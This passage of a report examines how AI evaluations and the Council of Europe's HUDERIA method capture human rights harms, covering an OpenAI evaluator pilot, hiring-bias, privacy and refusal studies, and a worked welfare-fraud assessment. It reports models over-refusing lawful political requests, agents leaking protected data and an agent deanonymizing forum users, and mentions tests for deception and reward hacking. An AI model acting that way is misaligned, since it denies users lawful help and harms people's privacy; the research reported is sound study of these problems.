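- **Transluce** has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games its training instead of doing the task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that the company is not paying for the work.

"Manipulation" in Transluce's list might relate to a user's freedom to form opinions. But it tests whether the model misbehaves, and a model can harm people's rights while doing exactly what its owner wants. A system that ranks dissidents by how dangerous they are to the government could be perfectly aligned with the security service that bought it, and would probably pass an alignment test.

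The evaluators' terms would still be a useful model for a human rights assessment. Apollo Research can publicly explain the limits on its work, and Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused. But NPR reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access chief executive Sam Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of that promise but welcomes the choice of evaluators.

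Redactions would be a bigger problem for human rights assessors than for these evaluators. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A trusted evaluator's conclusions can still give the public some reassurance, but a person asking a judge to overturn a decision about them needs the evidence.

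### Whether the tests should stay narrow

The companies have decent reasons for their short lists. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Help with a pandemic virus easily meets all five criteria, but biased hiring fails at least the novelty test, because employers discriminated long before AI.

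Keeping a framework narrow also has advantages. A threshold that can halt an expensive training run has to be clear, and staff have to believe in it. If a company added every right in the Covenants, its framework would probably become long, and testers would spend time on perfunctory checks of rights such as the right to culture, leaving less time for pathogens. Anthropic gives a version of this argument when it explains that it wants its policy to focus on the most important measures rather than address every obligation it has.

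The argument from severity is weaker than it looks because it depends on how severity is measured. Suppose a welfare agency in a large country uses a model to check five million claims, and the model wrongly stops payments to 2% of the claimants, or 100,000 people. If each loses $800 a month for six months, the total is $480 million, less than half of the $1 billion in OpenAI's definition, and there may be no deaths in any single incident. The definition is open-ended, so OpenAI could still treat this harm as severe, but nothing in the definition suggests that it should. Under the UN Guiding Principles, severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. By that standard, wrongly stopping payments to 100,000 people would rank among the more severe harms, as would a surveillance system that covers a whole population.

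In practice, companies also do not strictly require that a danger be measurable. OpenAI's list includes nuclear weapons development, which it acknowledges nobody can fully study outside classified settings, and loss of control, for which most of its tiers are exploratory. METR found that much of the redacted evidence on AI research at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. The companies are right to accept poor measurements when they think a danger is serious enough, and they could do the same for repression.

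Testers could look for rights harms in the laboratory by playing a recruiter or an asylum officer, just as they play a malicious user in weapons tests. A better objection to such tests is that rights harms depend on how a customer uses the model. A general-purpose model has no job applicants or asylum seekers to affect until someone deploys it, so a laboratory test may miss a harm or find one that never occurs. This is partly right, which is why later checks on particular systems matter. But weapons tests have the same difficulty, because the model does no harm until someone misuses it.

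It would probably be sensible to leave the catastrophic thresholds unchanged and give a few rights their own tests, with their own staff and a stated consequence for failing. Discrimination would be the easiest place to begin. A tester can give a model the same job application ten thousand times, changing only the name, and compare the scores. Someone then has to decide how large a difference counts as a failure.

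## Turning a right into a measurement

A tester turns a right into a number by picking a behaviour to represent it, counting how often that behaviour occurs, and deciding what rate is a failure.

### Discrimination

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models for racial bias in hiring. They took about 6,000 real American job adverts and invented pairs of applicants with the same age, education and work history, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. Each model played a hiring manager and answered yes or no when asked whether to give each applicant a phone interview.

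GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. That is a gap of 2.12 percentage points, somewhat more than the 1.6 points that an earlier experiment found among large American employers. Of the thirteen newer models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear difference. The apparent reversal since 2023 rests on a single older model, but the newer results are useful on their own.

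These averages don't show how often a name changed the decision for an individual applicant. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black names, gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. The published figures imply that in about 1,460 of those pairs it rejected the Black-named applicant and accepted her white-named double. Some of this may be a reaction to particular names rather than to race. But a model could have an average gap of zero and still reject many people because of their names, and someone who lost an interview that way isn't helped by another person gaining one.

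Testers can rarely find identical pairs of real people, so they also compare error rates between groups. British police run about 25,000 face-recognition searches a month against some 19 million custody photos, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software. At one setting, the software wrongly returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. For Black women the rate was 9.9%.

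The rates depend on how similar two faces must look before the software reports a match. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a stricter setting, which greatly reduced it. The stricter setting also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order a month later. The test had measured the bias well, but the chiefs could not use it to decide how many false matches to accept for a useful lead.

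### One hiring screen, two fairness tests

Measures of discrimination can also contradict each other. Suppose a company uses a model to screen 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In both groups, the model accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 200 |
| Qualified and accepted | 320 | 160 |
| Unqualified applicants | 600 | 800 |
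| Unqualified and accepted | 60 | 80 |
| Total accepted | 380 | 240 |
| Selection rate | 38% | 24% |

The screen passes an equal-error test because the model makes mistakes equally often in both groups. The four-fifths rule, which US agencies set out in guidelines in 1978, compares the selection rates instead. It treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that the screen may be discriminating. Here the ratio is 24 to 38, or 0.63, so the screen fails.

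The same conflict arises with other numbers. If a screen accepts a share *t* of qualified applicants and a share *f* of unqualified ones, and a share *p* of a group is qualified, the group's selection rate is *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, their selection rates differ by (*t* − *f*) times the difference in *p*. In this example, the gap is 0.7 × 0.2, or 14 percentage points. It disappears only if the same share of each group is qualified or the screen accepts qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate.

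The company could pass the four-fifths rule by accepting 304 people from group B. But group B has only 200 qualified applicants, so at least 104 of the 304 would be unqualified. The company would then be accepting at least 13% of the unqualified applicants in group B, compared with 10% in group A, so the screen would now fail the equal-error test.

Both tests serve a worthwhile purpose. Equal error rates mean that a qualified person has the same chance of being selected whichever group she belongs to. The four-fifths rule flags requirements that shut out much of a group, even when the employer applies them to everyone.

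The choice between them has to come from the law because it depends on facts and judgments that are not in the table, such as what "qualified" means. If the job is flying aircraft and "qualified" means holding a pilot's licence, the employer can probably justify the gap. If it means five years of unbroken employment, the requirement may exclude many women who took time off to raise children, which may explain much of the gap between 400 and 200. The equal-error test takes those figures as given, but a court can ask whether the job needs the requirement and whether a different one would exclude fewer people.

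The law also limits how a company may fix the problem. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes, so adjusting the screen that way to satisfy the four-fifths rule could itself break the law. Other countries have different rules, so a vendor cannot decide once, for all its customers, which fixes are legal.

The name test would miss the problem if the model ignored names. American courts are now considering such systems. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

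### Privacy

Privacy is harder to measure because a model can violate it in several unrelated ways. The simplest is to repeat personal information from its training data. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, gave models the text that came just before each one in the original document, and checked whether they completed it exactly. Pythia-6.9b, an older open model, reproduced 13.6% of the items, and a version about forty times smaller reproduced 2.7%.

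A tester has to check each result against the training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) points out that a model given the prompt "please send an email to" will nearly always produce something that looks like an address, whether or not the address exists. In that study, 5,000 prompts containing only a blank email header produced an average of 374 real addresses from GPT-J-6B, another older model. Outsiders cannot run this check if the developer keeps the training data secret.

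But privacy covers much more than memorised addresses. In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient expects to share with a doctor but not with a bank's loan officer. A filter that looks for sensitive words cannot distinguish these cases because the words are the same in both.

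*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to test twelve AI agents on 936 office tasks involving email, calendars, documents and other applications. In one task, a recruiter asks an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent finds the candidate's background check and passes it on, although the manager does not need it. The agents leaked protected information in 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks. The average leakage rate was 17.1% for credit card details and 84.7% for personal preferences.

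The researchers designed the instructions to tempt agents into sharing too much, so these figures do not estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use. *CI-Work* (2026), another test of workplace agents, found violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9% across models and tasks. AgentCIScope also relies on an AI model to define a leak. The model played three people with different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept an item as protected only if all three agreed. They then had a model check the result against a privacy policy. This is a sensible way to build a test, but a court deciding whether an interference was arbitrary would also look at its purpose, its legal basis and the particular person affected.

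Neither kind of test would catch a model that identifies people from their public posts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) summarised the posts of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, removed names and direct links, and had an agent search the web for the users' identities. The agent correctly identified 67% of the users, and about nine in ten of the answers it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

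These users had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles before the researchers removed the links, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to hide. But a much lower success rate would still be useful to a security service with a list of anonymous critics. The agent used only public information, so a developer could get perfect scores on every extraction and leak test without measuring this danger.

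### Expression and access to information

The right to free expression includes the right to seek and receive information. Testers mostly measure it by counting an AI model's refusals. A refusal can be justified, such as when someone asks for help building a bomb, so a good test uses plainly lawful requests.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 such requests about peaceful politics and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the place names and the word for the government. Four models from Chinese developers refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24% of those about the foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about the invented place. For example, the Chinese model Kimi gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but refused when the request named Chinese cities and pointed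 the user to official channels.

The Chinese models refused requests for help organising people more often than requests for help expressing an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government. Models from American developers also refused 22.9% of the requests about China and almost none of the others. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek R1 both refused political content that showed hardly any malicious intent. Over-refusal therefore extends beyond Chinese models, although the gap in those models is much larger.

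The results also depend on the language of the test. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and those about other places shrank, but the models gave heavily qualified answers or sent the user elsewhere in 23% of cases, compared with 2% in English. A tester who counted only outright refusals would have missed these evasions, and would also miss fluent answers that leave out important facts.

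A refusal rate does not show who restricted the information. If a government bound by the right ordered the developer to block a subject, the order would have to pass the limitation test. If the developer blocked the subject out of caution, the user would have a weaker claim because the treaty binds states. Liu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether Chinese regulation caused the pattern they found.

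### Testing what models know about rights

Another group of benchmarks tests human rights reasoning directly. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot on the right to water. Its scenarios include an invented settlement where the public taps often run dry and private suppliers charge several days' wages for unsafe water. The model has to identify the type of violation, choose the rule that applies, rank the relevant rules and propose remedies.

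Gemini 3 scored 57.7% overall, GPT-5 53.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 50.8% and the much smaller Qwen 3.5-9B 33.9%. The three larger models picked the right treaty article in 72% to 77% of cases, but ranked the rules acceptably in less than a quarter. The scores for remedies, which a victim would care about most, mean little because the two people who rated a sample of the answers agreed on which were good enough hardly more often than chance.

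Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, used real judgments instead. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the state had violated the right. With minimal guidance, the model matched the court in 18 cases. When it was given a legal expert's step-by-step instructions, law students rated its reasoning as more thorough, but it matched the court in only 17 cases, the same number it would have matched by answering "violation" every time. Accuracy on so few cases, most with the same outcome, is very weak evidence of whether a model understands the law.

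Other benchmarks test whether models support limits on rights. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) uses 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, each in eight languages, for a total of 1,152. It scores eleven models' answers from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones, and most were more accepting in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

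A lower score on this scale is not always better, because a model that rejected every quarantine order would get an excellent score and still be wrong about the law. The scale can show that a model gives different answers in Hindi and Spanish, which is a fault, but it can't show which answer is legally correct.

Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026), in *UDHRBench*, have a similar problem. They put 1,124 questions about the Universal Declaration to four models and judged whether each answer upheld the relevant right:

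| Model | Upheld the right | Undermined it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73.1% | 11.2% |
| Fanar (Qatar) | 50.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemini | 48.8% | 35.8% |
| Grok | 45.4% | 42.1% |

The remaining answers were mixed or unusable. Two of the researchers wrote the questions and also judged the answers, and some of their judgments are stricter than the law. One question was whether the state may detain a person who has made credible public death threats but has not been violent. Grok and Gemini supported detention, with oversight by a judge, and the researchers marked both answers as violations of Article 9. But Article 9 forbids *arbitrary* detention, and in many countries a credible death threat is itself a crime. Other answers are more worrying, such as ChatGPT's answer that a state may accept a death-row prisoner as a volunteer for medical experiments. Because the totals include both kinds of answer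 and the questions were deliberately provocative, the totals are a poor guide to how often these models would undermine anyone's rights in practice.

### From the model's answers to the person affected

A model's effect on people depends on the whole system, including the instructions, the software around the model, the settings and the staff. A model can explain the right to asylum perfectly and still mistranslate an applicant's statement. Another might answer a quiz question about detention terribly but never influence a decision to detain anyone.

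Several of these studies show that a model's behavior can depend heavily on the system around it. When Samway and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to act as a defender of government authority, its average endorsement of limits on rights rose from 2.27 to nearly 5, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at about 2.4 under the same instruction. A ministry that buys a model can easily add such an instruction, and the developer's published score would then no longer describe the system in use. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the same model could leak over 10 percentage points more often in one agent framework than in another.

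Advice that is correct in theory can also harm the person who follows it. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 messages, based on reports by the UN and human rights groups, from invented people whose circumstances prevent them from using their rights. For instance, a stateless person has a right to protection from crime but may risk detention by going to the police. The messages only hint at such problems, as real requests often do.

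All fifteen models were better at recognising a person's situation than at giving advice the person could act on, by an average of 24%. GPT-6.1-Sol had a small gap, scoring 4.41 out of 5 for understanding and 4.17 for workable advice, but it scored only 3.08 for the safety of that advice. A benchmark that tests only whether a model can state the law would miss these problems with the advice. An AI model assigned the scores, but its ratings agreed well with those of people from the regions concerned on the sample those people checked.

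### Rights that no model test can capture

Some rights concern a procedure rather than an output. A fair trial requires that the accused can see the evidence, answer it, and have an independent court decide. Samway and colleagues mention a court in Shenzhen that uses a language model to help judges draft opinions. To judge whether such a trial is fair, someone has to examine the court, because the model's accuracy is not enough to show this. Even if the drafts were correct 99% of the time, the trial would be unfair if the judge signed them unread or the defendant could not find out what the model had been told. A much worse model might do no harm if the judge wrote the opinion herself and both sides could challenge the draft.

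The same applies to much of what happens to an asylum seeker. According to the same study, the British Home Office has piloted language models for summarising information about applicants' home countries. A tester could measure how many facts the summaries omit, but a fair decision also depends on whether the official reads the sources, sees the summary, and has time to correct it.

Putting numbers on rights can reveal harms that individual cases do not, though there is a real risk that a company will publish a good bias score and say it respects human rights. In the British police case, an officer looking at one false match could not know that such matches were far more common for Black women. It took thousands of comparisons to find that out, and by December 2025 the Home Office had bought a replacement that it said could run without significant differences between groups.

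Publishing the results also matters. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) shows that the office, Britain's data protection regulator, had only just learned of the bias, more than a year after the police chiefs did.

A bad result is usually more informative than a good one. If translation software has a high error rate in Tigrinya, an asylum office has reason enough not to use it for Tigrinya speakers, whatever the other tests show. If error rates are equal across languages, the office has ruled out one problem, but it still has to find out what happens to an applicant when the software mistranslates her statement.

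## HUDERIA: a rights impact assessment step by step

Before an asylum office relies on translation software, it can use a human rights impact assessment to find out what will happen to applicants when the software makes mistakes. The assessment examines a particular system in a particular place, including the staff who use it. The Council of Europe has published a method for such assessments called HUDERIA, a name formed from "human rights, democracy and the rule of law" and "impact assessment".

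### From a 2021 proposal to optional guidance

The method began at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, at the request of a Council of Europe committee doing preparatory work for the AI treaty. In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) set out a design of more than 300 pages to help organisations comply with a future treaty. It included a questionnaire that would produce a risk score and guidance on the team's next steps, and an "assurance case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the team had met its goals.

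The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted a much shorter and looser method on 28 November 2024. A year later it adopted the first supporting materials, which cover context-based risk analysis (COBRA). The Council of Europe published the two together in April 2026, in about 60 pages. The publication says the Committee of Ministers approved the COBRA materials on 25 February 2026, but in the decision itself, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), the ministers' deputies only "took note" of them.

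The difference has little practical effect because HUDERIA is voluntary. The Council of Europe describes it as guidance without legal effect that governments and companies may adapt, reorder or use in part. It also says that HUDERIA is not a means of implementing the treaty, and that the COBRA materials are neither best practices nor minimum standards. A state that uses HUDERIA therefore cannot assume it has met its duty under Article 16 of the treaty to manage risks.

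HUDERIA has four elements: COBRA, stakeholder engagement, the risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. The team then reviews its work for as long as the system is in use.

### Scoping the system and its risk factors

Suppose a national welfare agency pays benefits to two million people and wants software that flags possible fraud. A caseworker will check each flag and decide whether to stop the payments.

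COBRA starts with desk research. The team writes down what the software is for, what data it will use and how much people will intervene in its decisions. It also lists the groups the software may affect and who is responsible for what. At the agency, the affected groups should include claimants and their children. They should also include caseworkers, since the software could be used to monitor their work or put them under pressure.

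The team then looks for risk factors, which are features of a system or its surroundings that go with a higher chance of harm, whether or not they cause it. The Council of Europe provides 34 questions in three groups:

| Context | Questions | Examples for the welfare agency |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 10 | Are the people affected already vulnerable? Do old fraud records reflect past discrimination? |
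| Design and development | 16 | Could something other than AI meet the need? Does the data represent all claimants? |
| Deployment | 8 | Do caseworkers understand the software's limits? How much does it influence their decisions? |

One of the design questions is about measures of performance other than accuracy. Suppose 1% of the two million claims are fraudulent, and the software flags 80% of those and 2% of the honest ones. It is then right about 97.8% of all claims, but about seven in ten of its flags are wrong, because it flags 39,600 honest claims and 16,000 fraudulent ones.

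If caseworkers correct nine in ten of the wrong flags, 3,960 honest people still lose their benefits. If they are rushed and accept most flags, the number could be several times higher. The Council of Europe warns that human oversight can be "illusory" when staff rely too heavily on a system's output.

Next, the team works out which rights the software might affect. The Council of Europe provides a catalogue of seventeen areas of concern and a list of sectors, with the areas most relevant to each. Public benefits come under the family life and social care sector, which has seven areas, including privacy, equality and social security. Those seven don't include justice, the area that covers ways to challenge official decisions, so a team that relied only on the list could forget to ask how a claimant would appeal.

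The list is more helpful to the asylum office. Asylum has no area of its own in the catalogue, but the list names translation and interpretation under migration and border control, so an assessor who uses it has a good chance of thinking of the mistranslated statement.

### Triage and the "zero questions"

After a first estimate of how severe and probable each harm is, the team decides how much more assessment the system needs, a step called triage. The team can stop if it expects no impact on rights, or only insignificant or unlikely ones. It can also stop if it finds the system incompatible with human rights and drops it. If serious harm is possible, it should continue. Software that sorts the agency's post by department would probably need no further assessment, unless a misdirected letter could cause someone to lose her appeal.

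Triage also includes what the Council of Europe calls "zero questions", which help the team decide whether to build or use the system at all:

- Is AI suitable for this problem, or would existing methods do better?
- How well will the system meet the organisation's needs?
- Will its effects be fair across the groups it affects?
- Is the available data good enough?
- Are there enough staff and money to control the risks?
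- Could someone misuse the system, or use it for something else?

The first question may be the most valuable for the welfare agency. If most overpayments come from honest mistakes on a confusing form, a clearer form might save more money than the software, without profiling anyone.

The answers help the team to judge whether the system's benefits outweigh its risks, and the team may count social benefits beyond the system's main purpose. This comparison favours the agency, which can more easily put a figure on the fraud it expects to prevent than on the distress of a family without income. The team must separately consider whether the system is incompatible with human rights, so a large saving should not justify a violation, but the Council of Europe gives no criteria for incompatibility.

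In their 2021 proposal, Leslie and colleagues had the questionnaire display the word "STOP" if a team could not establish a legal basis for its system. The 2026 questions contain no such instruction.

### Consulting the people affected

In the second element, the team consults people the system may affect. It first identifies the relevant groups, especially those at most risk and with least influence over the design. It then considers its own blind spots, a step the Council of Europe calls "positionality reflection". After that, it sets objectives, chooses a method and holds the consultation.

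The reflection on blind spots can change the result. A team of engineers and fraud investigators, none of whom has claimed benefits, might see a three-week suspension as an inconvenience. A claimant without savings could tell them that she would miss her rent and might lose her home. The team would then have to treat the harm as much more serious.

The Council of Europe recommends that consultations be accessible and inclusive, and that organisations publish their findings and plans. But it leaves the team to decide whether to consult anyone. The UN Guiding Principles are firmer, since they expect companies to consult affected people directly where they can.

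### Scale, scope, reversibility and probability

The third element is the detailed assessment. The team works out how each harm could happen, then assesses it on four variables:

- **Scale** is how serious the harm is for the people who suffer it. It is also called gravity.
- **Scope** is how many people the harm affects and for how long.
- **Reversibility** is how far those people can return to their earlier situation, or an equivalent one, and how much effort that takes.
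- **Probability** is how likely the harm is to occur, judging by data, expert opinion and knowledge of the setting.

Scale, scope and reversibility make up severity. For each, the team also has to ask whether some groups would fare worse than others. If the software wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants overall but 30% of those with no fixed address, the overall rate hides very high exposure in one small group.

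The team should also consider the combined effect of similar systems. A wrong fraud flag does more damage if the housing office and the tax authority use it too.

### Ranking two harms

The Council of Europe does not provide a scoring scale, so the scores below are illustrative. They run from 1 to 4. Because 4 is the worst score, the table scores irreversibility instead of reversibility.

| Possible harm | Scale | Scope | Irreversibility | Probability |
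|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits wrongly stopped | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Needless processing of personal data | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Wrongly stopping benefits can leave a person unable to pay for food or rent, but it affects relatively few people. The agency can repay the money, though it cannot undo an eviction. Needless data processing, such as analysing bank records that do not help to detect fraud, intrudes on all two million claimants. The harm to each of them is less serious, and the agency can delete most of the data.

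Which harm the agency should deal with first depends on how it combines the scores:

| Rule | Benefits wrongly stopped | Needless data processing | Higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four scores | 24 | 48 | Data processing |
| Multiply all except probability | 12 | 16 | Data processing |
| Use the 2021 risk index | 6.5 | 7 | Data processing, narrowly |
| Rank by gravity | 4 | 2 | Stopped benefits |

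Data processing comes first even when the agency leaves out probability, because multiplication allows a mild harm to many people to outweigh a grave harm to a few.

Leslie and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by adding the scores and giving less weight to the number of people affected. Their index adds the gravity score, between 0.5 and 2 points for the number of people affected, and the likelihood score. Stopped benefits get 4 + 0.5 + 2, and data processing gets 2 + 2 + 3. Both totals count as "high" risk, so the team would have to examine both. But a one-point change in a score can change the risk level. If the team gives stopped benefits a 3 for gravity, because the 2021 scale reserves 4 for harms such as death or irreversible injury, the total falls to 5.5 and the risk becomes "moderate".

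The index was meant only for a first estimate. The full assessment followed UN guidance by putting severity first and giving probability a secondary role or none.

The scores are also only ranks. A harm scored 4 for gravity is worse than one scored 3, but not necessarily twice as bad as one scored 2. If the agency decided that each step in gravity was ten times worse than the last, it could replace 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Multiplying would then give 6,000 for stopped benefits and 240 for data processing, even though nothing about the software or the claimants had changed.

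Probability is also hard to score because it can refer to one person or to the whole group. An honest claimant has about a 0.2% chance of wrongly losing her benefits, which suggests a score of 1. It is almost certain that this will happen to at least one of the two million, which suggests a 4. A 4 doubles the product for stopped benefits to 48, the same as the product for data processing. The score for data processing is the same either way, because the software would process everyone's data or nobody's.

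HUDERIA lets users choose the combining rule. A team may use numbers, a risk matrix or a written judgement. The Council of Europe says that any rule may take account of both grave harms to a few people and lesser harms to many, but it does not say how to weigh them against each other when they conflict, as they do here.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which sets out a method for EU-funded researchers, takes a clearer position. It was written as ethics advice and is not official EU guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averages across rights. A good result on privacy therefore cannot hide a bad one on social security.

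Ranking harms by gravity is probably the best rule for the welfare agency when it cannot fix everything at once. It fits human rights law better than multiplication does, because a claimant who loses her income has the same complaint whether ten or ten thousand others share it. The agency should still address low-ranked harms. Needless data processing, for example, may be illegal whatever its score, and if deleting two columns from a database would fix it, the agency should do so immediately.

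### The mitigation plan and later reviews

The fourth element is a plan for dealing with the harms the team has found. The Council of Europe suggests four kinds of action, in order of preference:

| Action | What it means | Example for stopped benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Change the system so that the harm does not arise | Keep paying until an investigation has confirmed fraud |
| Mitigate | Make the harm smaller or less likely | Have a second caseworker check each decision to stop payments |
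| Restore | Return people to their earlier situation | Repay the money and clear the claimant's record |
| Compensate | Make up for what nobody can restore | Pay damages to a family that lost its home |

The order matters because compensation may be cheaper for the agency than prevention. A finance department might prefer repaying a few thousand people each year to hiring more caseworkers, but under the hierarchy the agency should prevent the harm first.

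The finished plan should name who is responsible for each action and, where appropriate, explain how the people affected can seek a remedy. The team can also return to the zero questions now that it knows more. If the only safe design needs so many caseworkers that it saves no money, the agency has a good reason to drop the software.

The team should repeat the assessment when the system or the conditions it operates in change. If parliament relaxes the rules on living with a partner, for example, software trained on older cases may keep flagging couples who now comply with the law. The Council of Europe recommends a monitoring plan that lasts until the system is retired, but sets no dates or triggers for a review. The agency would benefit from choosing its own triggers in advance, such as any change in benefits law or sudden rise in successful appeals.

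### Pilots and training

The main practical test took place in Ukraine in 2024 and 2025, under the country's Ministry of Digital Transformation. Leslie and Klymchuk, in *From Treaty to Practice*, describe six products:

- a video analytics platform
- assistive technology for people managing autism or recovering from trauma
- a career-planning tool
- a fitness app that uses computer vision
- a tool that fills in doctors' reports
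- a platform for analysing publicly available intelligence

Each company worked with a mentor with a legal focus. Participants asked for basic training in human rights, which the organisers provided. They also wanted more concrete examples of how severe a harm would be for different groups, and a tool for checking compliance with the EU AI Act at the same time.

These requests suggest that the companies found it hard to judge severity, even with a mentor. A company working alone would probably find it harder. The published COBRA materials contain many examples of risk factors but no worked examples of severity scores.

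Leslie and Klymchuk consider the pilot a success and call it a blueprint for putting the treaty into practice. Both have an interest in that conclusion, since Leslie led the 2021 proposal and Klymchuk advises a Ukrainian deputy minister. They do not describe any specific risk a company discovered or any product it changed or abandoned as a result. The pilot is good evidence that small companies can work through the method with help, but weak evidence that the method protects anyone.

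In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to the services of its AI sandbox, a programme in which start-ups develop products with advice from officials. The Council of Europe's November *Meeting Report* (2025) records that experts from the health and education ministries take part directly. Their involvement could help correct a company's assumptions about patients or pupils.

Most other activity has been training. About 90 people from justice ministries, data protection authorities, security services and other bodies attended a course in Strasbourg in June 2025. Participants at a workshop in Bucharest that September applied the method to a cybercrime scenario. In February 2026, practitioners met in Strasbourg to discuss workflows, grievance mechanisms and a planned online tool, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance*.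 A more demanding test would be to have several teams assess the same system, then compare their scores. If one team scored the gravity of wrongly stopped benefits as 2 and another scored it as 4, the method would need tighter definitions.

### Discretion and self-assessment

HUDERIA sets no rules, and its most obvious weakness is how much it leaves to the people who use it. The welfare agency could decide at triage that benefits are unlikely to be stopped, because caseworkers check every flag. It could then skip the consultation and the detailed assessment, publish nothing and still say that it had used HUDERIA, even though it had misjudged the risk.

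The people who make these choices usually want the system to go ahead. They have to take part because they know the software best, but they may also have a budget and a launch date to meet. The Council of Europe advises teams to consider bringing in outside experts, for example in human rights law, and mentions independent review as a safeguard for untested technology. It does not require anyone outside the organisation to check the result.

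Leslie and colleagues had proposed more protection against this. Their assurance case would have given outsiders a set of claims to check against evidence. They recommended an oversight board, with representatives of the people affected, for certain large projects with effects lasting ten years or more. The 2026 method includes neither, so an auditor or journalist checking an agency's assessment depends on whatever records the agency chose to keep and release.

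### The unfinished parts

The Council of Europe published HUDERIA before several parts of it had been written. The chapter on consultation refers readers to lists of questions and examples of methods that the responsible committee still had to write. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) shows that in April 2026 the committee had a draft of this material and discussion papers on roles and procurement. The committee set up a working group on how HUDERIA fits with other standards and postponed the templates.

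These gaps affect the steps where an inexperienced team most needs help. The welfare agency would have 34 questions about risk factors, but no official guidance on how to reach claimants who lack internet access or what to demand from a software supplier. The committee could build on the 2021 proposal, which had forms for each stage.

The COBRA materials also skip from Resources C to Resources E. The Council of Europe explains in a footnote that the committee considered a Resource D and may still include it. It does not say what Resource D would contain or why the committee left it out.

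### General-purpose models

HUDERIA fits general-purpose models poorly because the team has to begin by describing the system's intended purpose, its sector and the people it will affect. The welfare agency can do this, but a developer whose model writes code, translates letters and answers medical questions cannot, because its customers will decide how to use the model.

The developer could assess a sample of likely uses, but twenty uses and seventeen areas of concern make 340 combinations. Assessing four variables for each would take up to 1,360 judgements, before considering different groups or countries. Many combinations would be easy to dismiss. Even so, the sample might not include the most harmful use.

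The Council of Europe deals with part of this problem. COBRA includes a question about whether someone could repurpose the system. Its example is face recognition for logging in that is later used to look for petty criminals at a concert. In such cases, the Council says the assessment should be updated or repeated. That works if the organisation that repurposes the system knows about HUDERIA and wants to apply it, but the developer may never hear of the change.

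The method is more useful to a customer that builds a particular product on a general-purpose model. But the customer also has to say whether the training data represents the people affected, and often only the developer knows this. It makes sense for the developer to test the model and share what it knows about the data, and for the customer to assess the particular use. The planned guidance on roles and responsibilities would be a good place to recommend this division of work.

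### Flexibility and wide adoption

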